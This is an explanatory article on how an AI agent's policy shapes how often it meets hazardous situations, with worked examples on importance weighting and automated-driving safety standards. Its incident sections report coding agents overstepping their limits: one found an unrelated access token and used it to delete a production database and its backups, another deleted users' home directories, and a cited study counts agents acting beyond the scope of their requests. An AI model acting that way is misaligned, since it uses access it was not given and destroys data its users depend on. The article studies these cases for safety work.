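# How an Agent's Policy Changes the Frequency of the Hazardous Situations It Meets

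## Policies, states and hazard frequencies

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. A coding agent, for example, reads files, runs commands and edits a program until the program works. An agent's actions therefore influence how often it ends up in dangerous situations. Developers who train an agent to behave well in a dangerous situation need to know how common that situation is. A frequency measured on the existing agent may be badly wrong for the retrained one, because training changes the actions the agent takes and therefore the situations it meets.

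The problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions. It has become a practical concern since companies began giving agents access to live systems. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent searched the code instead of asking for help, found an access token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete a storage volume. The volume held both the production database, the live one that customers depended on, and its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups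 in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a 30-hour outage followed. The hosting provider eventually recovered the data from its own backups, as Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) note in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*.

An agent that had stopped earlier, at the credential mismatch, would not have held the token, so it would never have been one command away from deleting the database.

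### Agents, states and policies

At each step of a task, the agent's environment is in some *state*. For a coding agent, the state includes the contents of the files and databases, the credentials the agent can access and the conversation so far. The agent takes an *action*, such as running a command, and the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. One run from the opening request to the end of the task is an *episode*. The *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has seen. In current coding agents, its core is a trained language model, but the policy also includes the software around the model, which determines what input the model receives and which of its commands run without a human's approval.

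A *hazardous situation* is a state in which one wrong action can cause serious harm, but a good action may still avoid it. The *hazard frequency* h(π) is the share of episodes in which policy π reaches the hazardous situation. It does not measure how often the agent then takes a wrong action.

Theorists more often count time than episodes. The *state-visitation distribution*, d^π, gives the share of its time that policy π spends in each state. In the discounted form that Mandal (2026) uses in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, the share for a state s is

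d^π(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · Pr(s_t = s), with the sum running over steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here s_t is the state at step t when the agent follows π. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later steps count for less. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares of all states add up to 1. With γ = 0.99, a visit at step 100 counts about 37% as much as a visit at the start.

A hazard can seem much rarer when measured by time than by episodes. Suppose an ambiguous delete command appears in 1% of episodes and takes up one step of a hundred-step episode. It then fills only about 0.01% of the agent's undiscounted time but occurs in 1% of users' tasks. For rare hazards, the episode measure h(π) is therefore usually more natural than the time measure d^π. The two are closely related, though, and much of the mathematics exists only for d^π.

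The states an agent visits and how often it meets hazards both depend on its policy, so researchers distinguish two kinds of data. *On-policy* data come from the policy that a developer is training or evaluating. *Off-policy* data come from a different policy, which *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) calls the behaviour policy. A company's logs of its deployed agent are on-policy data for that agent. Once the company retrains the agent, the same logs are off-policy data for the new version.

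### A coding agent with production credentials

A small invented example makes the size of the effect visible. A coding agent has two ways to finish a certain kind of task. It can take a shortcut that uses production credentials, or it can take a careful route that stays in the staging environment. It takes the shortcut with probability p. The hazardous situation is an ambiguous delete command on a live database: the agent is about to clean something up, and it is unclear whether the target is disposable. The shortcut leads there in 2% of episodes. The careful route leads there in 0.02%, perhaps because somebody has mislabelled a server. The hazard frequency is then

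h = 0.02p + 0.0002(1 − p) = 0.0002 + 0.0198p.

At p = 0.5 this gives h = 0.0101, or about one episode in a hundred. If retraining lowers p to 0.05, h falls to 0.00119, or about one episode in 840, which makes the hazard roughly 8.5 times rarer. The databases, the credentials and the users' requests are all unchanged. The hazard frequency falls by a somewhat smaller factor than p does because the careful route also leads to the hazard occasionally.

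The mix of hazards also changes. Before retraining, 99% of the ambiguous deletes come from the shortcut. After retraining, 16% come from the careful route, which may produce a different kind of confusion for the agent to resolve.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to the shortcut probability p. The study gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a directory, and recorded whether they did anything outside the scope of the request, such as deleting the only copy of a credentials file. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the model and the software around it. A single model, Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across frameworks, which is a good reason to treat the surrounding software as part of the policy. The value p = 0.5 is higher than any of these rates and serves mainly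 to keep the arithmetic simple, but putting the lowest and highest measured rates into the formula still gives values of h from 0.00024 to 0.0057, a factor of about 24.

Kaya and colleagues came closer to observing a hazard frequency directly. They planted a superuser's name and password in an application table of a test database, then gave four small open-weight models identical tasks under accounts with restricted permissions. Each model ran 1,008 trials. Qwen3.5-9B encountered the password in 70 of them, Gemma-4-12B in 34, Ministral-3-8B in 2 and Granite-4.1-8B in none. Most of the tasks were written to contain some hazard, so these are not deployment frequencies. The researchers also made this count after seeing their first results. The comparison still shows that, with the same databases and instructions, one policy can meet a hazard in 7% of trials and another in none.

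### Oversampling and importance weights

Rare hazards are hard to train on. At h = 0.00119, a developer would have to run about 840,000 ordinary episodes to get a thousand examples of the ambiguous delete. It is more sensible to create the situation on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made in the meantime. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

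Training of this kind contains far more hazards than deployment does, and a model fitted to it without correction would be fitted to a world in which hazards are everywhere. An *importance weight* corrects the proportions. Each example's loss (the number that training tries to make small) gets multiplied by

weight = share in deployment ÷ share in training.

In the average loss over the training mix, each kind of example counts in proportion to its training share. Multiplying each example's loss by its weight replaces that share with its deployment share. The weighted average is therefore the average loss the model would incur in deployment, provided that the hazard examples in the training mix resemble the real ones.

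Suppose hazards make up 20% of the training mix in the coding example, with one example per episode. The correct weights before and after retraining are as follows.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut probability p | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Hazard frequency h | 0.0101 | 0.00119 |
| Correct weight on a hazard example | 0.0505 | 0.00595 |
| Correct weight on any other example | 1.237 | 1.249 |

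The old hazard weight, 0.0505, is correct for the agent the developer measured, but it becomes wrong as soon as training makes the agent more careful. If the developer keeps using it, the objective weights the ambiguous delete as if it were 8.5 times more common than it now is.

Adding hazards to the training mix and then shrinking their influence to almost nothing improves precision. In 5,000 examples drawn at deployment frequencies, the retrained agent would meet about six hazards, and what it learned from them would depend heavily on which six they were. The oversampled mix contains a thousand hazards, whose combined influence is the same on average but is based on a much broader sample.

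Hazards deserve extra influence because more is at stake, but that influence should come from the loss, where the penalty for destroying a customer's database can be thousands of times larger than the penalty for asking a needless question. The importance weight should reflect only how often the situation arises. If a developer inflates the weight to account for severity, it mixes frequency with severity, and the developer cannot tell what the weight should be when h changes.

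### Why a hazard frequency changes

Retraining is not the only thing that can make a measured frequency out of date, and the remedy depends on the cause.

In the coding example, the cause is the agent's own route through an unchanged environment. A real example emerged in July 2026, when OpenAI investigated reports that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. OpenAI calls such deletions extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, reproduces the explanation from Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI. In the most common case, the agent was running with full access and without a sandbox, which normally separates an agent from the rest of the machine. The model tried to redefine $HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, to point to a temporary directory, then deleted the real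 home directory by mistake. The user had not asked for $HOME to change. On the same computer and with the same request, a policy that created temporary directories differently would not have reached that delete command.

Hazard frequency can also change because the environment reacts to the agent. Reinforcement learning traditionally assumes that the rules of the environment stay fixed while the policy improves. Mandal studies cases where they change in response to the policy, such as a recommendation policy that alters its audience's behaviour or a traffic-routing policy that alters congestion. In the coding example, operators who see the retrained agent behaving carefully might trust it with broader credentials. If that doubled the danger of the shortcut from 2% to 4%, the new hazard frequency would be 0.00219 instead of 0.00119. Reactions can also reduce a hazard. Kaya and colleagues report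 that after the PocketOS deletion, the hosting provider changed its interface so that deletions take effect only after a delay. When the environment reacts, the figures 0.02 and 0.0002 in the formula depend on the policy, and it is no longer obvious that repeated measuring and retraining will converge.

Finally, there is outside drift, meaning changes that would have happened whatever the agent did, such as a company moving to another database system or a new kind of customer arriving with different requests. Results from Kaya and colleagues suggest how much a change of system could matter. One of their tasks asked the agent to summarise recent support notes, one of which contained a malicious instruction. The same four models read that note in 55 of 72 trials on the database ClickHouse, 51 of 72 on PostgreSQL, and none of 72 on the messaging system Kafka, where they mostly failed to read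 the data at all.

In principle, a developer can separate these causes by experiment. Running the new policy in a frozen copy of the old environment isolates the effect of its route. Keeping the old policy in service for a while reveals drift, since any change in its hazard frequency cannot come from retraining. The remaining change is due to the environment's reaction. In practice, this reaction is hard to separate from drift, because a reaction to the new agent often affects the old one too. For example, a delay on deletions protects everybody who uses the interface.

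### When a wrong weight does harm

A wrong weight does not make an agent worse if the model can choose its behaviour in each state independently and has enough training to find the best behaviour in each. Training minimises a weighted sum of losses, one for each state. Because the choices are independent, the sum is smallest when each loss is as small as possible. Multiplying a loss by 8.5, or by any other positive number, does not change which behaviour minimises it. With any positive weights, such a model would learn to ask for confirmation before an ambiguous delete and to carry out routine deletes without asking.

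The weights matter when the agent must treat different situations the same way. Suppose instead that the model is too coarse to distinguish the ambiguous delete from the routine delete that occurs in all other episodes, so it must ask for confirmation in both cases or in neither. Let a needless question carry a loss of 1 unit and a wrong deletion a loss of L units, and assume that not asking in the hazardous situation always leads to a wrong deletion. Asking is the better policy when hL exceeds 1 − h. The break-even value of L is about 98 at the old weight, h = 0.0101, and about 839 at the correct weight, h = 0.00119. For any L between those values, the two weights lead to opposite policies. If L is 300, an agent trained with the old weight will ask a needless question in nearly every episode, losing about 1 unit per episode to prevent an expected loss of 0.36 units.

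Here the error makes the agent too cautious, which some developers might accept. The opposite error is more worrying. If retraining for speed raised p from 0.05 to 0.5, the weight carried over from the careful agent would be too small by the same factor of 8.5, and with L at 300 the new agent would not ask when it should.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which the policy must use the same action probability, α, in two different states, and the data come from a policy that acts at random. An earlier method, Off-PAC, corrects for the difference in actions between the old policy and the new one but leaves the states at the old policy's frequencies. It finds no direction of improvement at any value of α, even though α = 1 is clearly best. Multiplying each state's contribution by d^π(s)/d^μ(s), where μ is the policy that gathered the data, makes the updates point toward α = 1. Ignoring the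 mismatch in state frequencies can still lead to correct updates when the policy has a separate table entry for every state. In two simulations, one of balancing a pole on a cart and one of HIV treatment, the methods performed about equally well at first, while the learned policy still resembled the data-gathering one. The corrected method performed better as the two policies became less alike.

The evidence that importance weights affect large neural networks is mixed, even though these networks share parameters across all situations, which suggests that the weights should matter a great deal. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights influence deep networks early in training, but that the influence fades with further passes through the data if the network can classify every training example correctly, because it can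 then fit one example without misclassifying another. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained this theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Some of the effect returned when Byrd and Lipton added L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that restricts how freely a network can fit its data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found a similar pattern in its experiments, where weights shifted the predictions of a linear model that could not separate two overlapping classes but made no difference to a more flexible network that could.

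These results are about classifiers, and it is uncertain how far they carry over to coding agents. The weights may still matter even in a very large model, because fitting every training example does not ensure ideal behavior in every state. A deployed agent constantly meets files, commands and requests that no training example contained. Developers also stop reinforcement learning long before the agent succeeds in every episode, so training may well end in the early phase, when Byrd and Lipton found that weights do have an effect.

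## Meeting a hazard and failing in it

Even a correct importance weight only helps the agent behave better after a hazard has arisen. An agent can also do less harm by getting into hazardous situations less often. At PocketOS, the coding agent would have avoided the hazard if it had stopped at the credential mismatch. Even once it had the token, it could have checked what the storage volume contained before deleting it.

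### The rate of harm

The *failure rate given the hazard*, f(π), is the probability that policy π causes the harm once it is in the hazardous situation. Multiplying it by the hazard frequency gives the rate of harm, the share of all episodes in which the harm occurs:

c(π) = h(π) · f(π).

If an episode can reach the hazard more than once, f must cover everything that happens after the first arrival. Both factors depend on the policy, since h is determined by what the agent does before it first reaches the hazard and f by what it does afterwards.

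Suppose the coding agent with the risky shortcut gets one in ten ambiguous deletes wrong, so f = 0.1. The developer can improve how the agent handles ambiguous deletes, reduce the probability p that it takes the shortcut, or both.

| | h | f | c | Episodes per wrong deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing agent, p = 0.5 | 0.0101 | 0.1 | 0.00101 | 990 |
| f halved | 0.0101 | 0.05 | 0.000505 | 1,980 |
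| p cut to 0.05 | 0.00119 | 0.1 | 0.000119 | 8,400 |
| Both changes | 0.00119 | 0.05 | 0.0000595 | 16,800 |

Halving the failure rate prevents half of the wrong deletions, while changing the route prevents 88% of them, even though the agent is no better at resolving an ambiguous delete.

An agent that takes a more careful route to avoid hazards may be slower, and one that refused every task would have a hazard frequency of zero but would be useless. The training objective therefore has to reward finished work as well as penalise harm.

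### The term that staged hazards leave out

Training usually changes a policy in small steps, so what matters is how c responds to a small change. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters, and let ∇ denote the gradient, the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The product rule gives

∇c = h∇f + f∇h.

The first term, h∇f, is the effect of handling the hazard better. The second, f∇h, is the effect of meeting it less often.

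Suppose the developer starts each hazard episode inside the hazardous situation and gives it a fixed weight w, equal to the old agent's hazard frequency. The objective for these episodes is w·f, and its gradient is w∇f, which equals the first term at the start of training. The second term is missing because the developer, not the agent, decided that the episode would contain a hazard.

The coding example shows what this omits. If p and f are separate parameters, then c = (0.0002 + 0.0198p) · f. At p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the derivative of c with respect to p is 0.00198, so lowering p by 0.1 would prevent about two wrong deletions in every 10,000 episodes. The weighted objective, 0.0101f, does not contain p, so it gives the agent no reason to take the shortcut less often.

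Remeasuring the hazard frequency after training corrects the weight but does not make p part of the objective. A developer could measure and retrain until nothing changed and still have an agent that takes the shortcut too often, which is one way a stable model can fall short of an optimal one.

In a large neural network, p and f are not really separate, because the same parameters influence both. Practice with ambiguous deletes might make the agent more careful earlier in the task. It might also make it more willing to use production credentials, since it has learned to use them without causing damage. The weighted objective does not favour the first outcome over the second.

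Training on complete episodes accounts for both how often the agent meets the hazard and how often it then fails. When an episode ends in a wrong deletion, reinforcement learning can penalise the actions that led there, including the shortcut. But the existing agent deletes the wrong thing only once in 990 episodes, so this penalty would rarely apply. A reasonable compromise is to start the staged episodes earlier, at the credential mismatch, so that they include the agent's choice of route. The weight must then reflect how often credential mismatches occur, which probably depends less on the agent than the frequency of ambiguous deletes does.

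### A different mix of hazards

The figure of 0.000119 assumes that f stays at 0.1 when the agent changes its route. But f is an average over different kinds of ambiguous delete, and retraining raises the share of these deletes that the agent meets on the careful route from 1% to 16%.

Suppose the agent fails in 9.7% of the ambiguous deletes it meets by the shortcut and in 40% of those it meets by the careful route, where a mislabelled server gives it little reason for suspicion. On the old mix, f averages 10%, and the weakness with mislabelled servers barely affects the average. On the new mix, f rises by almost half, to 14.5%, although the agent behaves exactly as before in each kind of situation. The rate of harm is 0.000173, so the change of route has reduced harm by a factor of 5.8 instead of 8.5. Mislabelled servers now account for 44% of the wrong deletions, up from 4%.

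A failure rate measured on the old agent's hazards can therefore be out of date even if the agent's handling of every hazard stays the same. The remedy is to give each kind of hazard i its own frequency and its own failure rate, and to add up the products:

c = Σ h_i · f_i.

This only works for kinds of hazard the developer has recognised. Retraining also affects which hazards to stage. A set of a thousand ambiguous deletes copied from the old agent's logs would include about ten from the careful route, whereas a set that matched the retrained agent would include about 160.

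### Exposure in car safety

The fullest engineering treatment of these ideas comes from automated driving, where safety standards already divide risk into factors that resemble h and f. The main standard, ISO 26262, covers harm from malfunctions in a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Analysts list *hazardous events*, each of which combines a malfunction with a driving situation, such as weak brakes with a pedestrian ahead. They then score each event on three aspects:

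- *Severity* is the extent of the injuries that could result.
- *Exposure* is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
- *Controllability* is how well the people involved could still prevent the harm, with a higher score when prevention is harder.

*Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) explains how the standard combines the scores. Exposure runs from 0 to 4 and the other two from 0 to 3, and the three scores are added. A total of 10 puts the event at level D, which has the strictest requirements for design and testing. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A. If the total is lower, or if any aspect scores 0, the standard adds no requirements. One point corresponds to roughly a factor of ten, so adding the scores roughly multiplies the quantities behind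 them. An analyst who misjudged exposure by a factor of 8.5, as the old measurement does in the coding example, could therefore set the level wrong by almost a full step.

Exposure corresponds to h. The failure rate f covers both the malfunction and everyone's failure to prevent the harm. Severity is part of the loss.

For a car with a human driver, analysts can estimate exposure from statistics about how people drive, because a brake system does not choose the car's speed or its distance from the car in front. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) argues that this does not work when the system under analysis does the driving, because its earlier decisions determine which situations it meets later. Avoiding dangerous situations is an important part of how such a system stays safe.

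Their example is a fault that limits braking on dry asphalt to 4 m/s². With a human driver, the analyst has to work out how often the driver would need to brake much harder than that. An automated car that detects that its brakes are weak can slow down and leave a larger gap. Even with good brakes, how often it needs to brake hard depends on how it drives. If its designers program it to treat braking above 3 m/s² as uncomfortable, it will plan ahead and should very rarely need to brake much harder than 4 m/s².

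Warg and colleagues warn that taking exposure as an input here risks a circular proof. The exposure figure determines how reliable the brakes must be, but it depends on a driving style that the designers have yet to settle. For example, if analysts accept less reliable brakes because the comfort rule makes hard braking rare, the car's safety depends on a rule that its designers see as a matter of comfort. Somebody may later relax that rule to make journeys faster, without realising that the brakes are no longer good enough.

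Measuring exposure on the road, instead of asking experts to score it, does not solve this problem. De Gelder and colleagues had 20 experienced drivers each drive a 50-kilometre route six times, which produced 63 hours of recordings. They counted 1,300 occasions on which the vehicle ahead slowed down (20.6 per hour), 297 on which another vehicle cut in (4.7 per hour), and 291 on which the car approached a slower one (4.6 per hour). They then simulated an adaptive cruise control system, with a human driver as backup, in many variations of these scenarios and estimated how often each would lead to at least a moderate injury. Cut-ins were less than a quarter as common as slowing vehicles but led to an estimated three times as many such injuries per hour (1.75 × 10⁻⁵ against 5.7 × 10⁻⁶). In the simulations, the backup driver could hardly ever prevent the harm when a vehicle cut in.

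These estimates combine the failure rate of one driver with the hazard frequency of another. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) object in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that exposure cannot be independent of the automated system. De Gelder and colleagues partly concede this. They found that the scenarios did not occur at a constant rate, suggested that the driver was one likely influence, and advised reconsidering the exposure figures if such factors differ in deployment.

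The composition effect arises here too, because the speeds and gaps in the simulated scenarios also came from the human recordings. An automated car that leaves a longer gap might attract more cut-ins but have more room to react to each one. Its exposure would then rise while its failure rate per cut-in fell.

One of de Gelder's tests resembles the brake example. When the researchers limited the simulated car's braking to 3 m/s², the risk from slowing vehicles rose about fiftyfold, but the car still followed at its usual distance. The increase is a fair measure of how dangerous weak brakes are for a car that doesn't adjust for them, but probably a large overestimate for one that does.

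Putze and colleagues also examined ISO 21448, a companion standard for harm that happens without a malfunction, for instance because a sensor can barely detect sheets of ice on the truck ahead. Besides exposure, this standard uses a factor called *occurrence*, the probability of meeting a condition that triggers dangerous behaviour. Like exposure, occurrence can depend on the policy, since a car that seldom follows trucks will seldom meet falling ice. Putze and colleagues also propose that controllability should include what the automated system can do to avoid harm, because the existing definition mentions only people.

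### Limits on consequences

Warg and colleagues propose to take exposure out of the top-level safety requirements altogether. Their *quantitative risk norm* starts from consequences, which it sorts into classes ranging from a frightened pedestrian to a death. Each class has a maximum frequency. Designers then define types of incident, such as a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h, and work out how much each type contributes to each class. If F_jk is the frequency with which incidents of type k lead to consequences of class j, the norm requires

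Σ_k F_jk < F_j^max for every class j.

In an illustration with invented figures, 70% of those low-speed collisions cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. Ten such collisions would use seven units of the allowance for light injuries and three of the allowance for moderate ones. If the total for either class exceeds its allowance, the designers have to lower the limit for at least one of the incident types that contribute to it.

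The norm limits c and leaves the designers free to choose h and f. A cautious car with ordinary brakes and a faster car with excellent brakes can both satisfy it, and the limits remain valid when the designers retrain the driving policy. Gyllenhammar (2025), in the thesis *Efficient Strategies for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, stresses the further advantage that designers can sort every possible accident into a small number of types, whereas they can never be sure they have listed every hazard.

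The norm cannot show that a car that has not yet driven will stay within the limits. To show that, designers still need to estimate how often the car will meet each hazard under the new policy and how often it will fail. Warg and colleagues accept that much of this work remains and place it in the design of the system instead of in the requirements. They also acknowledge that stating a permitted number of deaths is controversial. Limiting only the total would also be ethically inadequate, since hardly anyone would accept a car if all the permitted deaths were of children.

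### Choosing speed and braking together

*Precautionary safety* is an attempt to connect the norm to decisions on the road. The car chooses its speed and distances in advance, so that the accidents it could statistically expect stay within the limits. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, split the probability of an accident L into parts that can be written, in simplified form, as

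P(L) = Σ P(S) · P(E | S) · P(L | S, E),

where the sum runs over scenes S and adverse events E. A scene might be a narrow street at a certain speed, and an adverse event might be a pedestrian stepping into the road. The first two factors together correspond to h and the last to f. The car's tactical decisions influence which scenes it enters. Its evasive response, such as how hard it brakes, influences whether the event ends in an accident.

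These two decisions depend on each other. How fast the car may safely drive depends on how hard it can brake, and how hard it should brake depends on its speed and on the traffic behind. The procedure therefore alternates between them:

1. The car takes a provisional tactical decision and a provisional evasive response, and estimates the probability of each kind of accident.
2. It compares these probabilities with the limits in the norm and updates the tactical decision.
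3. It updates the evasive response to suit.
4. It repeats the estimate and both updates until neither decision changes.

In the case study, a pedestrian may walk into the road in front of a car while another vehicle follows behind. Braking hard protects the pedestrian but may cause a rear-end collision. If no vehicle is following, the car can plan to brake harder, so it is better at avoiding pedestrians. A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop from 50 km/h in about 12 metres. If a vehicle behind makes braking above 4 m/s² too dangerous, the car can drive at only about 35 km/h if it is to stop in the same distance.

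A safety analysis that fixed the exposure before looking for the best braking response would miss this connection. The alternating procedure also has an advantage over measuring and retraining an agent, because the car can run many cycles on its own models before it acts, without driving at each trial speed.

The result depends on how accurate those models are. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren) calls for continuous data from the road to confirm, update or reject the models of exposure and of other people's reactions. It also lists as unsolved how to extend the approach to every relevant kind of accident and whether the approach can handle the full complexity of an automated car. The newest version, described in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar,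 de Campos and colleagues, 2026), still relies on a simulated case with one jaywalking pedestrian and one trailing vehicle. The simulation convincingly shows how h and f interact, but it is not yet evidence that the method keeps real cars within a norm.

### Crash rates measure the product

Real cars provide good measurements of c. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

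Nobody can tell from these two numbers how much of the improvement came from each factor. Waymo's cars might get into hazardous situations as often as people do but fail in them 5.6 times less often, or they might get into 5.6 times fewer and fail in them just as often. Waymo adjusts the human figure for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which matters because the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. The adjustment removes differences in exposure due to where passengers want to go, but not any due to the car's own speed, following distance or caution at junctions.

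A passenger deciding which car to ride in cares about the product, which is the car's overall crash rate. A developer who wants to improve the car needs to know both how often it meets a hazardous situation and how likely it is to crash in one. The developer could get these factors by counting hazardous situations in the driving logs, whether or not they ended in a crash.

Waymo's improvement over human drivers also varies by type of crash. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear injury crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. Front-to-rear crashes make up about 17% of the human crashes that the company sorts by type, but 53% of its own. Developers who staged hazards in the same proportions as human crash records would spend much of their effort on intersections, where few of Waymo's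 crashes now happen.

### Hazards the agent cannot influence

Some hazards arrive regardless of what the agent does, and for these it seems reasonable to treat exposure as fixed. If h does not depend on the policy, then ∇h = 0 and the second term of the gradient vanishes, so training on staged hazards with a fixed weight omits nothing from the gradient.

Several safety analyses rely on this assumption. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) assumes an average time between encounters with pedestrians for each type of road. Dividing that time by the average time the risk norm requires between accidents gives the highest acceptable probability of hitting the pedestrian in one encounter. If a car met a pedestrian every 10 hours and the norm allowed one such accident every 10 million hours, the car could hit a pedestrian in at most one encounter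 in a million.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models hazards separately from the driving policy and varies how often the policy fails in them. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ in every hazardous state, the probability of an accident exceeded 3% after 9,100 hours of driving. According to the study, demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁶ may be very challenging. Where a policy can influence how often it meets hazards, reducing that frequency may be easier than proving another tenfold improvement in its failure rate.

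The assumption also holds less often than it seems to. A car can't control whether a pedestrian steps into the road 15 metres ahead, but its speed determines how dangerous that is. Braking at 8 m/s², it stops in under 5 metres from 30 km/h, but from 60 km/h it needs more than 17 and hits the pedestrian. The same event therefore creates a different hazardous situation at each speed, because the state includes the car's speed. The car also chooses which roads to take, so it can change how often it meets pedestrians even if the time between them is fixed for each type of road.

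In the coding example, the agent does not affect how often somebody mislabels a server. On the careful route, a mislabelled server leads to an ambiguous delete in 0.02% of episodes, both before and after retraining. But the retrained agent takes that route in 95% of episodes instead of 50%, so the share of all episodes with this hazard rises from 0.01% to 0.019%. The developer can reuse the 0.02% because it describes the environment, but has to re-estimate how often the new agent takes each route.

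## How far a policy change can move a rare hazard's frequency

Before a retrained agent has run, its developer has the old agent's records and can compare the new policy with the old one state by state. If the two policies choose nearly the same actions in every state, common situations will be roughly as frequent as before, but the frequency of a rare hazard can change by a factor of hundreds.

### The performance difference lemma

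The basic tool for comparing two policies is the *performance difference lemma*, usually credited to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Let J(π) be the total discounted reward that policy π can expect. In the notation of Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the lemma is

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A^π(s, a)], where s follows d^π′ and a follows π′.

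The *advantage* A^π(s, a) is how much better the agent does by taking action a in state s and then following the old policy π than by following π from s onwards. The factor 1/(1 − γ) turns an average over time into a total. In words, the gain from switching to π′ is the sum of the advantages of its actions over the states that π′ visits. The old agent's records can show the advantages in states it often visited, but not how often the new agent will visit each state.

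The "reward" can be anything that adds up over an episode. If it is 1 for the first arrival at the hazardous situation and 0 otherwise, then without discounting J is the hazard frequency h. In the coding example, the old agent has h = 0.0101, so the advantage of the shortcut is 0.02 − 0.0101 = 0.0099 and that of the careful route is −0.0099. The retrained agent takes the shortcut in 5% of episodes, so the lemma gives a change of 0.05 × 0.0099 − 0.95 × 0.0099 = −0.00891, which equals the fall from 0.0101 to 0.00119. The old records are enough here because both agents face the choice of route in every episode.

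Suppose retraining also gives the agent a habit of running a clean-up script on the careful route, which raises the danger there from 0.02% to 0.5%. This adds 0.0048 to the probability of danger in each episode on that route. The new agent takes the route in 95% of episodes, so h is 0.00575. A developer who weighted the increase by the old agent's 50% would predict 0.00359, which is more than a third too low.

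The error is the product of the two changes, 0.45 × 0.0048, so it would be negligible if both were small. Kakade and Langford prove more generally that, for a small step from one policy towards another, weighting by the old policy's states gives the right rate of change, and the error grows with the square of the step.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) uses the lemma with the two policies' roles swapped. This version sums over the old policy's states, but each action's value assumes the agent follows the new policy afterwards. The old records do not contain those values either.

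### A bound on absolute change

Achiam and colleagues limit how far apart the two visitation distributions can be:

Σ |d^π′(s) − d^π(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · E[D_TV(s)], where s follows d^π.

The sum on the left runs over all states. D_TV(s), the *total variation distance*, is the amount of probability that the new policy moves from some actions to others in state s. The right-hand side averages this distance over the states the old policy visits, so a developer can calculate the average from old records.

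The proof works by tracking displaced probability. If the new policy moves a share D_TV(s) of its probability in state s to other actions, at most that share of visits to s leads to a different next state. Each displaced visit counts twice, once as a loss for the state the agent would have reached and once as a gain for the state it reaches instead, which gives the factor of 2. In the worst case, the agent never rejoins its old path, so every step after s is displaced, with a total weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

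With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 198. If the policies differ by 0.001 on average, the distance between the distributions is at most 0.198. Each set of shares adds up to 1, so total gains equal total losses, and no state can gain or lose more than half of this distance, or 9.9 percentage points. A situation that filled 30% of the old agent's time will fill between about 20% and 40% of the new agent's. But a hazard that filled 0.01% of the old agent's time could rise to 9.91%, about 990 times its old share.

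The worst case can occur in an ordinary environment. An agent that used to stay almost entirely in safe states might adopt a new policy with a 0.1% chance at each step of loading production credentials, which then stay in its session and leave it one command away from disaster. With γ = 0.99, the agent spends 9.0% of its discounted time in this hazardous situation. The situation occurs in 9.5% of hundred-step tasks.

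The bound is no more informative about a decrease, since a frequency of 1 in 10,000 can drop to zero while changing by only 0.0001. Kakade and Langford give a two-state example in which ordinary gradient training taught the agent to stay in one state. The share of time it spent in the other state fell from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷, a factor of two million. Learning then nearly stopped, because further improvement depended on visits to that other state.

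### Relative change along a path

An importance weight depends on the ratio between frequencies, so a developer who stages hazards needs to know the relative change. If one path to the hazard contains 200 actions, its probability is the product of the probabilities of those actions and of the environment's responses. When the developer divides the path's new probability by its old one, the response probabilities cancel if the environment has not changed, leaving a product of 200 ratios, one per action.

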